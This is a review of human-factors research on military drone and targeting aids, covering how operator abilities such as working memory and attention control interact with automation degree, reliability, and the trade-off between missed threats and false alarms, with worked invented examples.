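Many drone crews work in twos or threes, so a service may care more about the crew's ability than about any one person's. In *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014) had two-person teams run a simulated air defence. Partners communicated through a chat window, where an automated aid also sent advice. They tested two levels of workload and three levels of reliability for the aid.

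Heavier workload made teams perform worse, but less so when the aid was reliable. Of several working memory measures, spatial working memory (the ability to hold positions and layouts in mind), averaged over the two partners, best predicted team performance. Teams did better when they sent more messages about enemy locations and more friendly messages, and worse when they used more words overall. McKendrick and colleagues recommend considering both spatial working memory and communication when choosing operators and teams. However, the findings about messages are correlations, and teams may write more because they are losing.

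*Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2024) describes two alternatives to averaging a team's scores that researchers have used for personality: how much the members differ, and the lowest member's score. Which measure best predicts performance affects how a commander should form crews. Suppose four operators with scores of 80, 80, 40 and 40 are to work in pairs. If performance follows the average, the pairing makes no difference overall. If the weaker partner limits the crew, mixed pairs give two crews at 40, while pairing like with like gives one crew at 80 and one at 40. If the stronger partner can cover for the weaker, mixed pairs are better. Team averages cannot distinguish between these cases, so McKendrick and colleagues' result supports testing spatial working memory but gives little help in deciding who should work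 together.

### Working back from the performance required

Selection usually starts with a person and predicts their performance, but a planner often needs to start with a mission and work out what kind of operator, or how light a workload, it requires. *Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014) describes models that can do this, built from experimental data on people supervising several drones. In the data, workload and the quality of messages on the network both affected performance, and the size of both effects depended on the operator's working memory.

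They compared three kinds of model:

- **Linear regression** fits a straight-line relationship. It predicts reliably when conditions resemble those in the experiment.
- **Gaussian process regression** fits a flexible curve and reports how uncertain it is, with more uncertainty where data are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues recommend it for predictions beyond the conditions tested.
- **A Bayesian network** links workload, message quality, working memory and performance by probabilities. A planner can fill in whichever of these they know and calculate the likely values of the rest.

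The Bayesian network is the one that supports backward reasoning. The invented probabilities below show how it works, leaving out message quality for simplicity.

| Chance of meeting the mission standard | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with high working memory | 95% | 80% |
| Operator with low working memory | 85% | 40% |

If a mission requires at least a 75% chance of success under heavy workload, the planner needs an operator with high working memory. If none is available, the planner has to lighten the workload, perhaps by assigning fewer drones, and then either type of operator will do. The same table can help to assess an operator who has never taken the test. If half of all operators have high working memory and this one meets the standard under heavy workload, the probability that this operator has high working memory rises from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40),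 or 67%. One successful mission is modest evidence of ability, and a planner would need a few more before relying on it.

This approach treats selection and workload as substitutes, which suits a service that can change the number of drones more easily than it can change its operators. However, the results depend on the accuracy of the probabilities, which came from one laboratory task. A new aid or message format would change those probabilities and require new data.

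### Skill at the job itself

A service can test candidates on a sample of the work instead of testing a general ability. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people who are good at a task by hand are also good at noticing when automation gets it wrong. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, by comparing when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised automation that did part or all of the work of finding and resolving conflicts, and had to step in when it failed.

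People who were better at doing the task by hand intervened faster and more accurately. This makes sense, since a person who can see that two aircraft will meet can notice that the software has missed the conflict. But much of the difference between people remained unexplained, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest looking for other cognitive skills involved in supervision. Supervising differs from doing the task by hand at least in that the operator must keep checking while nothing appears to be wrong.

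Tests already exist for some abilities that might be among those other skills, such as working memory and sustained attention. *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* looked at both in connection with "cognitive lock-up", in which a person dealing with one failure is slow to respond to the next. For example, a drone supervisor preoccupied with a lost video link might take too long to notice that another drone has left its route.

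Evidence from air defence also supports work samples. In *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, Saqer and Parasuraman (2014) had people defend against simulated attacks under low and high workload, with no automation or one of two levels of it. Working memory and baseline performance on the task both predicted how well people supervised and how effectively they used the automation. A baseline session costs more than a paper test because it requires a simulator and some instruction. A service could use the paper test to shortlist candidates, then choose among them with the simulator.

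Manual skill has a drawback as a selection standard, because people acquire it by doing the task and automation takes away that practice. A service that chooses supervisors from experienced controllers will eventually run out of candidates unless it keeps some people doing the task by hand.

### Technological fluency

Manual skill is also hard to test for a system that does not exist yet. Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory and research institute are therefore trying to describe a more general aptitude. *Identification of Knowledge, Skills, Abilities and Other Behaviors to Predict Technological Fluency* (Neubauer, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) defines technological fluency as the ability to guide and operate new systems that learn, at close to their best performance, with little or no formal training. For example, a fluent sergeant given an unfamiliar drone controller in the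 field would learn to use it, find out where it fails and adjust it to the local terrain.

The definition covers more than being good with computers, because an operator can also change how a learning system behaves. Neubauer and colleagues sort the likely predictors into five categories:

1. Disposition and motivation, such as openness to new experience and a habit of teaching oneself
2. Cognitive abilities, such as spatial skills, working memory and reasoning about probabilities
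3. Social and teaming skills, such as clear communication
4. Adaptability, such as flexible thinking and comfort with uncertainty
5. Knowledge and experience of AI, including video gaming

They present the list as preliminary and say that experiments must show which items predict fluency. The list contains more than 30 items, so even if none had any real effect, one or two would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A first study that found a few apparent predictors would therefore need repeating with new people. Researchers would also have to measure fluency separately from its supposed causes, by giving people unfamiliar systems and scoring what they do with them.

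Some of the most relevant skills lack good measures. In *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (August 2026), Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues review 192 articles and conclude that trust calibration and awareness of one's own thinking are especially important for working with AI, but that researchers have not yet developed a complete set of measures for either. Some questionnaires measure whether people think automation is perfect, but they record expectations before the work starts. Neither the review nor these questionnaires give recruiters a test of who will know when to doubt a particular aid.

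### Objections to selection

Most military operators have already passed a selection test. If everyone in a squadron has good working memory, the remaining differences are small and predict less. Suppose a service took only the top 30% of applicants on working memory. Within that group, a correlation of .43 would shrink to about .24. This does not mean that working memory has stopped mattering. Researchers can correct for the narrower range if they know how widely applicants' scores vary, and the corrected figure is the right one for recruitment. A squadron deciding which of its current pilots should supervise drones should expect something closer to the smaller figure.

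Fairness is harder to deal with. Groups can differ in their average scores. Men, for example, score higher on average than women on tests of mentally rotating objects. A strict cut-off turns a moderate difference in averages into a larger difference in who gets the job. If the average scores of two equal-sized groups differed by half a standard deviation and a service took the top 30% overall, it would accept about 39% of one group and 21% of the other.

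A service can defend such a result only if the test predicts performance on the actual job, and does so equally well for both groups. If the job involves matching compass directions, a test with rotating cubes may exclude people for a weakness that wouldn't affect their work. Testing candidates on a sample of the work is easier to justify, and so is changing the display. Software that turns the map to match the drone's view removes some of the mental rotation from the job, which reduces the need to select for that ability.

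Video game experience is a convenient measure that could mislead recruiters. It correlated .30 with performance using automation in the Air Force meta-analysis, and a recruiter could ask about it in one question. But Brady and colleagues note that the question usually captures hours played rather than skill, that no validated measure exists, and that nobody fully understands why gaming experience predicts performance. They also cite a separate meta-analysis that found only weak links between gaming skill and cognitive ability, and no evidence that playing games improves cognitive ability. A recruiter who favoured gamers might mostly be selecting people who have free time and like games.

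Selection also needs more applicants than posts. With the same correlation of .43, the expected gain falls from 0.50 standard deviations when a service takes 30% of applicants to 0.34 when it takes half, and to 0.15 when it has to take 80%. The usual answer is to use the tests for placement, so that nobody is turned away and each recruit goes to the job that suits them best, such as a busy post supervising several drones or a quiet radar watch.

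Sorting recruits between monitoring and multitasking posts works best when the jobs call for different strengths, and the meta-analysis gives only partial evidence that they do. Working memory and fluid intelligence predict performance in both, so the same recruits would tend to rank highest for both posts. Conscientiousness differs most clearly between the two as a predictor, but its correlations are small. Where recruits are scarce and the jobs draw on similar abilities, a service will probably gain more from improving the aid or the training than from sorting people.

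The last difficulty is that validating a test properly can take years. Researchers give the test to recruits, wait for them to finish training and start work, and then compare their scores with their performance. By the time a test is ready for one version of an aid, operators may be using another that places different demands on them.

Neubauer and colleagues reply that when technology changes quickly, a service should select for traits that predict performance across many systems, and they name spatial ability, gaming experience and general adaptability as candidates. Brady and colleagues similarly argue for tests of monitoring and multitasking, since those demands are likely to outlast any particular system. The US military may already own such tests, but little research has examined whether they predict performance with autonomous systems. Broad tests may also be less useful for selecting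 analysts who question a language model in plain English, because those analysts spend much of their time reading and judging text, while most of the evidence for the tests comes from tasks that involve watching maps, cameras and radar tracks. Neubauer and colleagues accept that future AI may require substantially different skills from earlier technology. To allow for this, a service could use a short work sample alongside the broad tests and rewrite it whenever the aid changes.

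## Choosing how much the aid should decide

Operators can be selected to suit an aid, but designers can also suit the aid to its operators by changing its degree of automation. *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) explains that this degree is usually described using four types of work that software can take over, listed in roughly the order in which people deal with a problem: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A car's reversing camera gathers information, and a night-vision display that marks a deer in the road also analyses it. A map application that proposes three routes helps with the choice, and an aircraft's autopilot acts. Within each type, the software can do a little of the work or nearly all of it. The degree of automation rises when the software takes on a later type of work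 or does more of the same type.

### One target, three versions

Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, used a simple targeting task. The operator sees a grid with three friendly and three enemy units and has to find which friendly unit and enemy unit are closest together. In the invented example below, the friendly units are guns and the distances are in kilometres.

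| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun A | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Gun B | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Gun C | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The right answer is gun B and target 3. A designer could build an aid for this task in at least three ways:

- **Sorted information.** The aid lists all nine pairs with their distances, grouped by target. The operator reads down the list, remembers the shortest distance so far and makes the choice.
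- **A recommendation.** The aid puts B–3 at the top of a short list, with A–2 below it. The operator accepts B–3 or picks something else.
- **An action unless vetoed.** The aid selects B–3 and sends the order to fire after ten seconds unless the operator cancels it.

Leidheiser's participants used aids much like the sorted list and the recommendation. The veto version goes further than that experiment did.

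Now suppose the aid shows the wrong distance for B–3. The true distance is 9 km, so the operator should choose A–2. An operator working through the full list is already comparing pairs, and may glance at the grid and see that gun B is far from target 3. An operator given a recommendation needs some reason to look beyond the top line. With the veto version, the operator has ten seconds to find the mistake, and the gun fires if they do nothing. But all three versions show the false distance, so an operator who reads the list without checking the grid will make the same mistake as one who accepts the recommendation.

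### Why a higher degree costs more when it fails

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance after the automation failed. These declines were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Griffiths and colleagues note that some later experiments did not find them.

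Textor's explanation is that a high degree of automation takes over the parts of a job that load working memory, so the operator can attend to something else. When the automation fails, the operator has to take those parts back at once, for a problem they have not been following. For example, a driver whose lane-keeping system stops working must first work out the car's speed, its place in the lane and what is nearby, whereas someone whose dictation software stops working can simply start typing.

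Griffiths and colleagues compared two degrees of automation. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Half the students had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and these students judged which pairs would conflict. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. Both aids handled the same 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six.

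Students with the aid that acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, but they did not fix significantly fewer of them. An airliner at 500 knots covers about three kilometres in that time. These students also trusted their aid considerably more. But students who used the highlighting aid intervened more often with aircraft that were in no danger.

Highlighting can be riskier than automatic resolution if the highlighting itself fails. In another air traffic experiment at the University of Western Australia, with 192 participants, some had highlighting, some had automatic resolution and some had both, and the automation failed only once. When participants had both and only the automatic resolution failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When the highlighting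 failed as well, their miss rate was 15 points higher than with automatic resolution alone. People who had only highlighting and lost it did worst, with a miss rate 42 points higher.

The researchers think these participants had relied on the highlights to decide where to look, so they paid no attention to an aircraft without one. The number of failures may explain why the two experiments had different results. Six misses in an hour and a half give people a reason to keep checking, but a single miss after a long run of good performance does not. Highlighting protected people from a bad decision by the software only when the highlighting itself was right, so designers need to consider where a check gets its information. In the gun example, showing the list beside the recommendation would not help if both used the same false distance, but an independent position report for gun B might.

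### Working memory and wrong advice

In *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2017) compared several degrees of automation, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Higher degrees improved performance when the automation was right and damaged it when the automation was wrong. Both effects were larger for people with lower working memory, as expected if a high degree of automation relieves working memory.

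Those people also trusted the automation more. This could help explain the greater harm, because someone who trusts an aid has less reason to check it. But people may also come to trust an aid because they found the task hard without it, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

Leidheiser's thesis, from the same group at Clemson University, reports different results. The participants were 40 students with an average age of 18 and 42 people with an average age of 70. While pairing units on the grid, they had to watch a panel of radio call signs that changed every five seconds and click when "Hunter-6" appeared. Each person did 80 trials with a table of all nine pairs and 80 with a table of the three closest pairs. Both tables were right in 80% of trials and contained false distances in the rest.

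| Correct answers | Students, aid right | Students, aid wrong | Older adults, aid right | Older adults, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pairs | 63% | 40% | 62% | 39% |
| Three closest pairs | 80% | 44% | 73% | 44% |

When the shorter table was right, it improved accuracy by 17 points for students and 11 for older adults. When it was wrong, they did no worse than with the full table, and possibly a little better, so there was no lumberjack effect in accuracy. One likely reason is that the full table was hard to use. Students had ten seconds per trial, and even with correct distances they got more than a third of the answers wrong. A high degree of automation can only lower accuracy on trials people would otherwise have got right, and there were not many of those here.

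Leidheiser also found that working memory did not predict complacency, which in this research means relying on an aid without checking it. After allowing for age, working memory explained 1.3% of the variation in complacency with the shorter table, and there was a slight trend for people with better memory to be more complacent.

The way Leidheiser measured complacency weakens this result. The score was largely the gap between a person's performance when the aid was right and when it was wrong. Suppose one operator gets 90% right with good advice and 50% with bad, while another gets 60% and 40%. The first operator would score as twice as complacent, with a gap of 40 points against 20, despite catching more of the aid's errors. If better memory helps people use good advice, a score like this could hide any protection that memory gives against bad advice.

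With the shorter table, accuracy on wrong trials averaged 44%, but the standard deviation was over 30 points, so some participants caught most of the errors and others caught almost none. Working memory explained 18% of the variation in older adults' overall accuracy with the full table and 11% with the shorter one, but it was not significantly related to students' accuracy with either.

### Older adults as a test case

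Several of these experiments recruited older people because working memory declines with age. Leidheiser's older group averaged 23 out of 75 on a working memory test, while the students averaged 38. Few soldiers are 70, so the results are indirectly relevant to a military designer. If low working memory makes a high degree of automation dangerous, the danger should be clear in older adults.

Textor describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues (2016) in which older adults did better with a higher degree of automation when it was right, and the higher degree did not hurt them more when it was wrong. Those with better working memory performed better when the automation was right. When it was wrong, everyone did badly regardless of working memory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good working memory protects people from bad advice.

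Textor suggested that the task had made it too easy to recover from wrong advice, that it had not included a high enough degree of automation, and that civilians might have found a military task strange. The new experiment therefore had older and younger adults dispatch taxis, at low and high workload, with an information aid and two degrees of recommendation. This time wrong advice hurt older adults, but no more than it hurt younger ones, and only when workload was low.

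That last detail counts against Textor's suggestion that low workload hid the effect in the earlier experiment, because the effect should then have appeared when workload was high. Busy operators may rely on any aid, even a plain information display, and so be unprepared for an error, but nobody has shown that this was the reason. The higher degree of automation and the familiar setting remain possible explanations for the difference.

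### Memory or attention

Part of the trouble may be that working memory is the wrong ability to measure. An operator comparing nine distances while call signs flash past may fail because they cannot hold "3 km" in mind for a few seconds, or because they forget it only when the radio panel distracts them. The usual memory test, which mixes memorising with sums, would give a low score in either case.

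Two later studies from the Clemson group also measured attention control. In one, people with better working memory made more accurate decisions with an information aid, but working memory made no difference with a recommending aid. The gap closed because people with lower attention control gained the most from the recommending aid's higher degree of automation. In the other study, attention control predicted accuracy in most conditions, even after accounting for working memory.

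Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, argue for the same view from a much wider range of research. They review six areas, including decision-making and multitasking, and conclude that much of what working memory tests predict may come from keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction, and only part of it from storage capacity. Engle proposed a theory of this kind more than twenty years ago, so the review comes from one side of the debate. Comparisons of overlapping abilities also favour whichever one the tests measure more accurately, so a good set of attention tests would predict performance better than a single memory test even if both abilities mattered equally.

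The dispute affects what a designer should build. If operators lose track of the shortest distance because they cannot store it, the aid could keep that distance on the screen. If they lose track because the radio interrupts them, the aid could hold routine messages for a few seconds until they have chosen a target. Both changes leave the decision with the operator. A recommendation helps with either problem, which makes it attractive when nobody knows the cause, but operators may follow bad advice.

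### When able operators do worse

In the experiments so far, automation did harm by making mistakes. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, found a possible drawback of a different kind. They used RoboLeader, the simulated agent that manages a team of robots, and varied how much it did but not how often it was right.

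Thirty people from the Orlando area each played the commander of a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. They had to keep the vehicles properly spaced, change the route when a threat or obstacle appeared, and watch for armed civilians on cameras covering every direction. In one mission they did all of this themselves. In another, RoboLeader kept the spacing. In a third, it kept the spacing and proposed new routes, which the commander could accept or change.

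| Average result | No RoboLeader | Spacing only | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all the benefit came from letting the aid set the spacing. Letting it set the routes as well made the job feel easier but did not help people find more targets.

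That average combined two different patterns. Wright and colleagues divided the participants into halves by their scores on a test of spatial orientation, with questions such as which way is east. The lower-scoring half found more targets with each increase in automation. The higher-scoring half did best when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, then fell back to about the lower-scoring half's level when it also handled the routes (p = 0.03 for the interaction). Without RoboLeader, the higher-scoring half answered 84% of the situation awareness questions correctly and the lower-scoring half 57%. RoboLeader raised the lower-scoring half's accuracy on these questions but not the higher-scoring half's, which had less room to improve.

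RoboLeader did not help find targets, so bad advice about targets cannot explain the drop. Wright and colleagues suspect that the skilled operators disengaged when the automated work no longer held their attention. If they are right, designers need to check how a degree of automation affects the operator's other tasks, because automating one task may worsen performance on another.

But the evidence for this is thin. A second spatial test, with rotated cubes, showed no such split (p = 0.88). Wright and colleagues report six tests of whether an ability or gaming experience changed the effect of automation on detection, situation awareness or workload. Two were significant, both at about p = 0.03, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. Each half also had only 15 people, so a few distracted participants could have produced much of the drop.

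Wright and colleagues also say in their summary that only people with high attention control benefited from increasing automation, which is the reverse of the Clemson result. They base this mainly on eye-tracking: as automation increased, the pupils of people with high attention control shrank, a sign of falling effort, while those of people with low attention control stayed the same. That difference was not significant (p = 0.11), and the two groups' workload ratings showed no sign of it (p = 0.86). Another weakness is that attention control was measured with a questionnaire. The claim is therefore too weak to set against the later work.

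### Learning the job and juggling tasks

The right degree of automation may also change as an operator learns. In *Expertise Development With Different Types of Automation*, Jipp had 61 novices control simulated air traffic over 16 trials with either an aid that gave information or one that made decisions. Their performance improved with practice and was better with the decision aid.

The abilities trainees needed depended on the aid and on how far they had progressed. The information aid put more load on working memory later in learning, because it gave trainees extra feedback to process. The decision aid demanded more information processing at the beginning. Jipp argues that trainees who are given a decision think about why the software chose it, and so learn the job faster. A trainee with a weak memory might therefore benefit from starting with recommendations, contrary to the common advice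 to learn the basics by hand. These results are for trainees with the aid switched on, so a military service would also need to know how they managed when it failed.

Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this line of work. Researchers have often looked for a connection between an ability and an aid without any reason to think that the aid supports that ability, so they cannot explain a connection when they find one. Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues instead propose matching the two from the start, by giving people who differ in multitasking ability an aid that reduces the need to multitask.

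The match helped with accepting aircraft and handing them off, but not with detecting conflicts, where the aid gave no benefit that an operator's abilities could change. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* extends the approach to the burden of supervising an imperfect aid. Multitasking ability could affect that burden as well as the aid's benefit.

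In the gun example, this kind of matching would make the aid's task depend on why operators choose badly. If they cannot compare nine distances, the aid should compare them. If the problem is that they are also listening for Hunter-6, it may be better to automate the listening and leave the choice of target to the operators.

### The break-even reliability

Whatever the cause, a designer deciding between information and a recommendation needs two numbers for each operator: how much the recommendation helps when it is right and how much it hurts when it is wrong. If r is the aid's reliability, the average effect of switching to the recommendation is

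net effect = r × gain − (1 − r) × loss

The switch makes no difference when the two terms are equal, which happens when

r = loss / (loss + gain)

The break-even reliability is the level above which the aid's recommendation gives the operator a higher average score than information alone. In the invented example below, Ellis depends heavily on the aid and Novak depends on it less. Their scores are the percentage of targets they judge correctly.

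| | Ellis | Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the aid is right | 10 points | 4 points |
| Loss when the aid is wrong | 30 points | 8 points |
| Break-even reliability | 30 / 40 = 75% | 8 / 12 = 67% |
| Net effect at 90% reliability | +6 | +2.8 |
| Net effect at 70% reliability | −2 | +0.4 |
| Net effect at 60% reliability | −6 | −0.8 |

At 90% reliability, both Ellis and Novak should have the recommending aid. Bad advice hurts Ellis almost four times as much as it hurts Novak, but at that reliability Ellis still gains more than twice as much from the aid as Novak does. At 60%, neither of them should have it. They need different versions only when reliability is between 67% and 75%, and even at 70%, Ellis does just two points better with the other version than with the recommending aid.

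Leidheiser's results have no break-even point, because the shorter table did not reduce accuracy even when it was wrong. At the 80% reliability in that experiment, the same calculation gives an accuracy gain of about 14 points for the students and 10 for the older adults. The figures in the Ellis and Novak example therefore do not apply to every task, so a designer has to measure them for the task at hand.

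The formula also weights every mistake equally. In targeting, bad advice may cause a strike on the wrong building, while a missed gain may mean a delay. If a commander gives each point lost to bad advice three times the weight of a point gained, Ellis's break-even rises to 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%, and Novak's to 24 / (24 + 4), or 86%. A recommendation with 90% reliability, which was clearly worthwhile for Ellis under equal weights, would then have no net benefit.

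The calculation also assumes that the loss from each error stays the same as the aid improves. People probably check less when errors are rare, so the loss should grow. Suppose the aid becomes 98% reliable and Ellis, who now hardly ever checks it, loses 60 points instead of 30 when it is wrong. The net effect is +8.6, higher than before, but a service that monitored only average accuracy would not notice that each failure now does twice the damage.

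### Setting the degree for a real crew

These sums suggest looking first at the aid's reliability in the conditions where the crew will use it, and only then at the operators. At 30% reliability, which Maven fell below in bad weather in the 2024 data, Ellis would lose 18 points with a recommending aid and Novak would lose 4.4, so both should have information only. If reliability is well above everyone's break-even point, everyone can have the recommendation. Individual settings are worth considering when reliability is between these levels, or when it moves in and out of that range during a mission, which is a case for adaptive automation.

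One operator's break-even point is harder to measure than to calculate, because the loss appears only in trials where the aid is wrong, and a good aid is seldom wrong. In Leidheiser's experiment, each person saw 16 wrong trials with each table. For someone who gets about half of such trials right, the standard error of the difference between the two tables is about 18 points, so a measured loss of 30 points could reflect a true loss anywhere from 0 to 65. Making the aid wrong more often during testing would give a more precise estimate, but not of the loss in normal use, because operators who meet frequent errors learn to look for them. A designer can get usable estimates by averaging over a few dozen similar operators, but not by testing one operator for an afternoon.

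For that reason, and because the experiments disagree, a working memory score is not a sound basis for choosing someone's degree of automation. Rovira and colleagues found that people with lower working memory had more to gain from automation as well as more to lose, so their result doesn't show whether a low score calls for more automation or less. Attention control looks more promising, but the evidence comes mostly from one university group. A service could not reasonably use it to set anyone's display until the results had been replicated elsewhere with military operators.

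A designer can be more confident in automating routine work first. In the convoy experiment, the routine task of keeping vehicles apart took operators' attention away from the cameras, and automating it improved target detection by almost 11 points. Automating such work also leaves the operator in charge of the most important decisions. When the aid does recommend a target, the screen should also show evidence that doesn't depend on the same data, so that the operator can check the recommendation.

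The veto version of the gun aid has the least evidence behind it. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation acted without asking, but it failed by not acting, and the students had to do what it had left undone. An operator with a veto has to stop an action already under way, in a few seconds, when the software has given no sign that anything is wrong. Before giving a crew such an aid, a service would need to test how many wrong actions its own operators stop in the time available.

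## Choosing between missed threats and false alarms

Once designers have settled how much an aid decides, they must choose how readily it raises an alert. A detector, such as the image-recognition software that draws Maven's yellow boxes, typically scores each object by how closely it resembles a target and marks every object whose score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also marks more harmless objects. Better software can reduce both missed targets and false alarms, but with any given detector, a crew can only reduce one by accepting more of the other.

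### A thousand images

Suppose a detector searches 1,000 satellite images, 20 of which show a missile launcher. Its hit rate is the share of those 20 that it marks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 980 that it marks. The rates below are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Launchers marked | 19 | 16 |
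| Launchers missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 20 |
| Total alerts | 117 | about 36 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | about 45% |

With the low threshold, the detector wrongly marks only one empty image in ten, but five alerts in six are false because empty images far outnumber those showing a launcher. If 100 of the 1,000 images showed a launcher, the same threshold would produce 185 alerts, of which 95 (51%) would be real. Two operators using the same software can therefore see very different shares of false alerts if one watches a quiet sector and the other a busy one.

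Switching from the high threshold to the low one finds three more launchers but adds about 78 false alarms, or 26 for each extra launcher. If each false alarm takes 30 seconds to check, an analyst spends 13 minutes on them for every extra launcher found. A commander who expects the launchers to fire within the hour would probably accept that, but one whose analysts are already behind might not. A false alarm is also much more serious if it could lead to a strike on a civilian lorry.

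These figures hold only if the operator checks every alert, which people may stop doing when most alerts are false. An operator who checks a random half of the 117 alerts from the low threshold will find nine or ten launchers, fewer than the 16 they would find by checking every alert from the high threshold. To find 16 with the low threshold, they would have to check at least 84% of its alerts.

### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

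*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, credits Meyer with the idea that each kind of error weakens a different response to the aid. False alarms reduce compliance with alerts, so a guard whose drone alarm keeps sounding for birds becomes slow to look up. Misses reduce reliance on the aid's silence as a sign that there is no threat, so a guard whose alarm has missed two drones watches the raw video all the time and stops answering the radio.

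*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to look for this pattern. Participants flew a simulated drone with no aid, with a perfect aid that monitored the aircraft's systems, or with one of two aids that were right 60% of the time. One erred mostly by giving false alarms and the other mostly by missing faults. False alarms made participants worse at catching faults, while misses did more harm to their other tasks because participants spent more time looking at the gauges.

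In a later experiment by the same group, however, false alarms reduced both responses and hurt people's other tasks at least as much as misses did (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007). This may be because false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who looks up and sees a bird knows at once that the aid was wrong, but may never learn about a drone that the aid missed.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored a drone with help from an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid tended to miss collisions or give false alarms, but behaviour still differed. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone aid. This difference in behaviour therefore does not depend on one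 error being easier to see. A commander who asks operators only how much they trust an aid could also get the same answer from a crew that ignores its alerts and a crew that constantly watches the raw video.

*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* found that people using a collision alarm in a simulated farm vehicle rated it as less reliable and trusted it less when its errors were more recent.

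### A gunner who also runs a robot

The main evidence that operators differ in which error harms them comes from *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008). The US Army was planning a tank with a crew of three and nobody assigned to its ground robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner seemed able to take on the robot, but in some runs the gunner dropped the task of finding and engaging targets, which could be fatal in battle.

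Chen and Terrence had 24 students, 20 men and four women, do both jobs in a simulator. On one screen they searched all around the tank for enemies to shoot and civilians to report. On another they used the robot to find targets elsewhere. They also answered a question over the radio every 33 seconds. Each student did three missions of 15 minutes, with a different robot task in each:

- watching video while the robot drove itself
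- watching the video, examining still pictures and marking targets on a map
- driving the robot with a joystick and marking targets

A target-recognition aid pointed towards enemies near the tank, using icons on the screen and a belt with eight vibrating pads. It never pointed to civilians. Each mission had ten enemies. For half of the students, the aid signalled all ten but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it signalled only two but gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence also counted ten occasions in each mission when the aid should not have signalled, so both versions were right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%.

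The students had rated their own attention control on a questionnaire. The table gives the share of enemies they found, averaged over the three missions.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Lower attention control | 73% (5 people) | 50% (7 people) |
| Higher attention control | 60% (7 people) | 62% (5 people) |

Chen and Terrence found a significant interaction between attention control and the type of error (p < 0.05). They conclude that misses did more harm to people with lower attention control, and false alarms to people with higher attention control. In their explanation, people with lower attention control struggled to do all the tasks at once and relied on the aid, which worked well when it signalled every enemy and badly when it signalled only two. People with higher attention control ignored many of the alerts from the aid prone to false alarms, and searched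 for themselves when they had the aid prone to misses. The two groups' ratings of trust in the aid did not differ significantly, so this is another case in which questions about trust did not reveal a difference in behaviour.

The table clearly shows that missed threats did more harm than false alarms to people with lower attention control. It doesn't show the reverse for people with higher attention control, who did about equally well with either aid. That reversal appears only after an adjustment for spatial ability, which also affected how many enemies people found. Giving equal weight to people with high and low spatial ability, as the analysis appears to do, changes the figures for lower attention control to 83% with the aid prone to false alarms and 49% with the aid prone to misses. For higher attention control, they become 53% and 70%. But sorting 24 people by two abilities and two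 aids makes eight groups, and two of those groups contained one person each. One of those two people found every enemy in all three missions. The claim that false alarms do more harm to people with good attention control therefore depends heavily on two students.

The explanation that people with lower attention control relied too much on the miss-prone aid is also slightly overstated. They found half of the enemies when the aid had signalled only a fifth, so they must have searched a good deal on their own.

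Results on the robot's targets followed the same pattern as the adjusted figures and were also significant. Chen and Terrence report another significant interaction for civilians near the tank, but their test statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.08, which falls short of the usual standard. The averages are still worth a designer's attention, because students spotted 36% of the civilians with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49% with the miss-prone one. An aid that constantly points towards possible enemies may leave a gunner less time to notice civilians.

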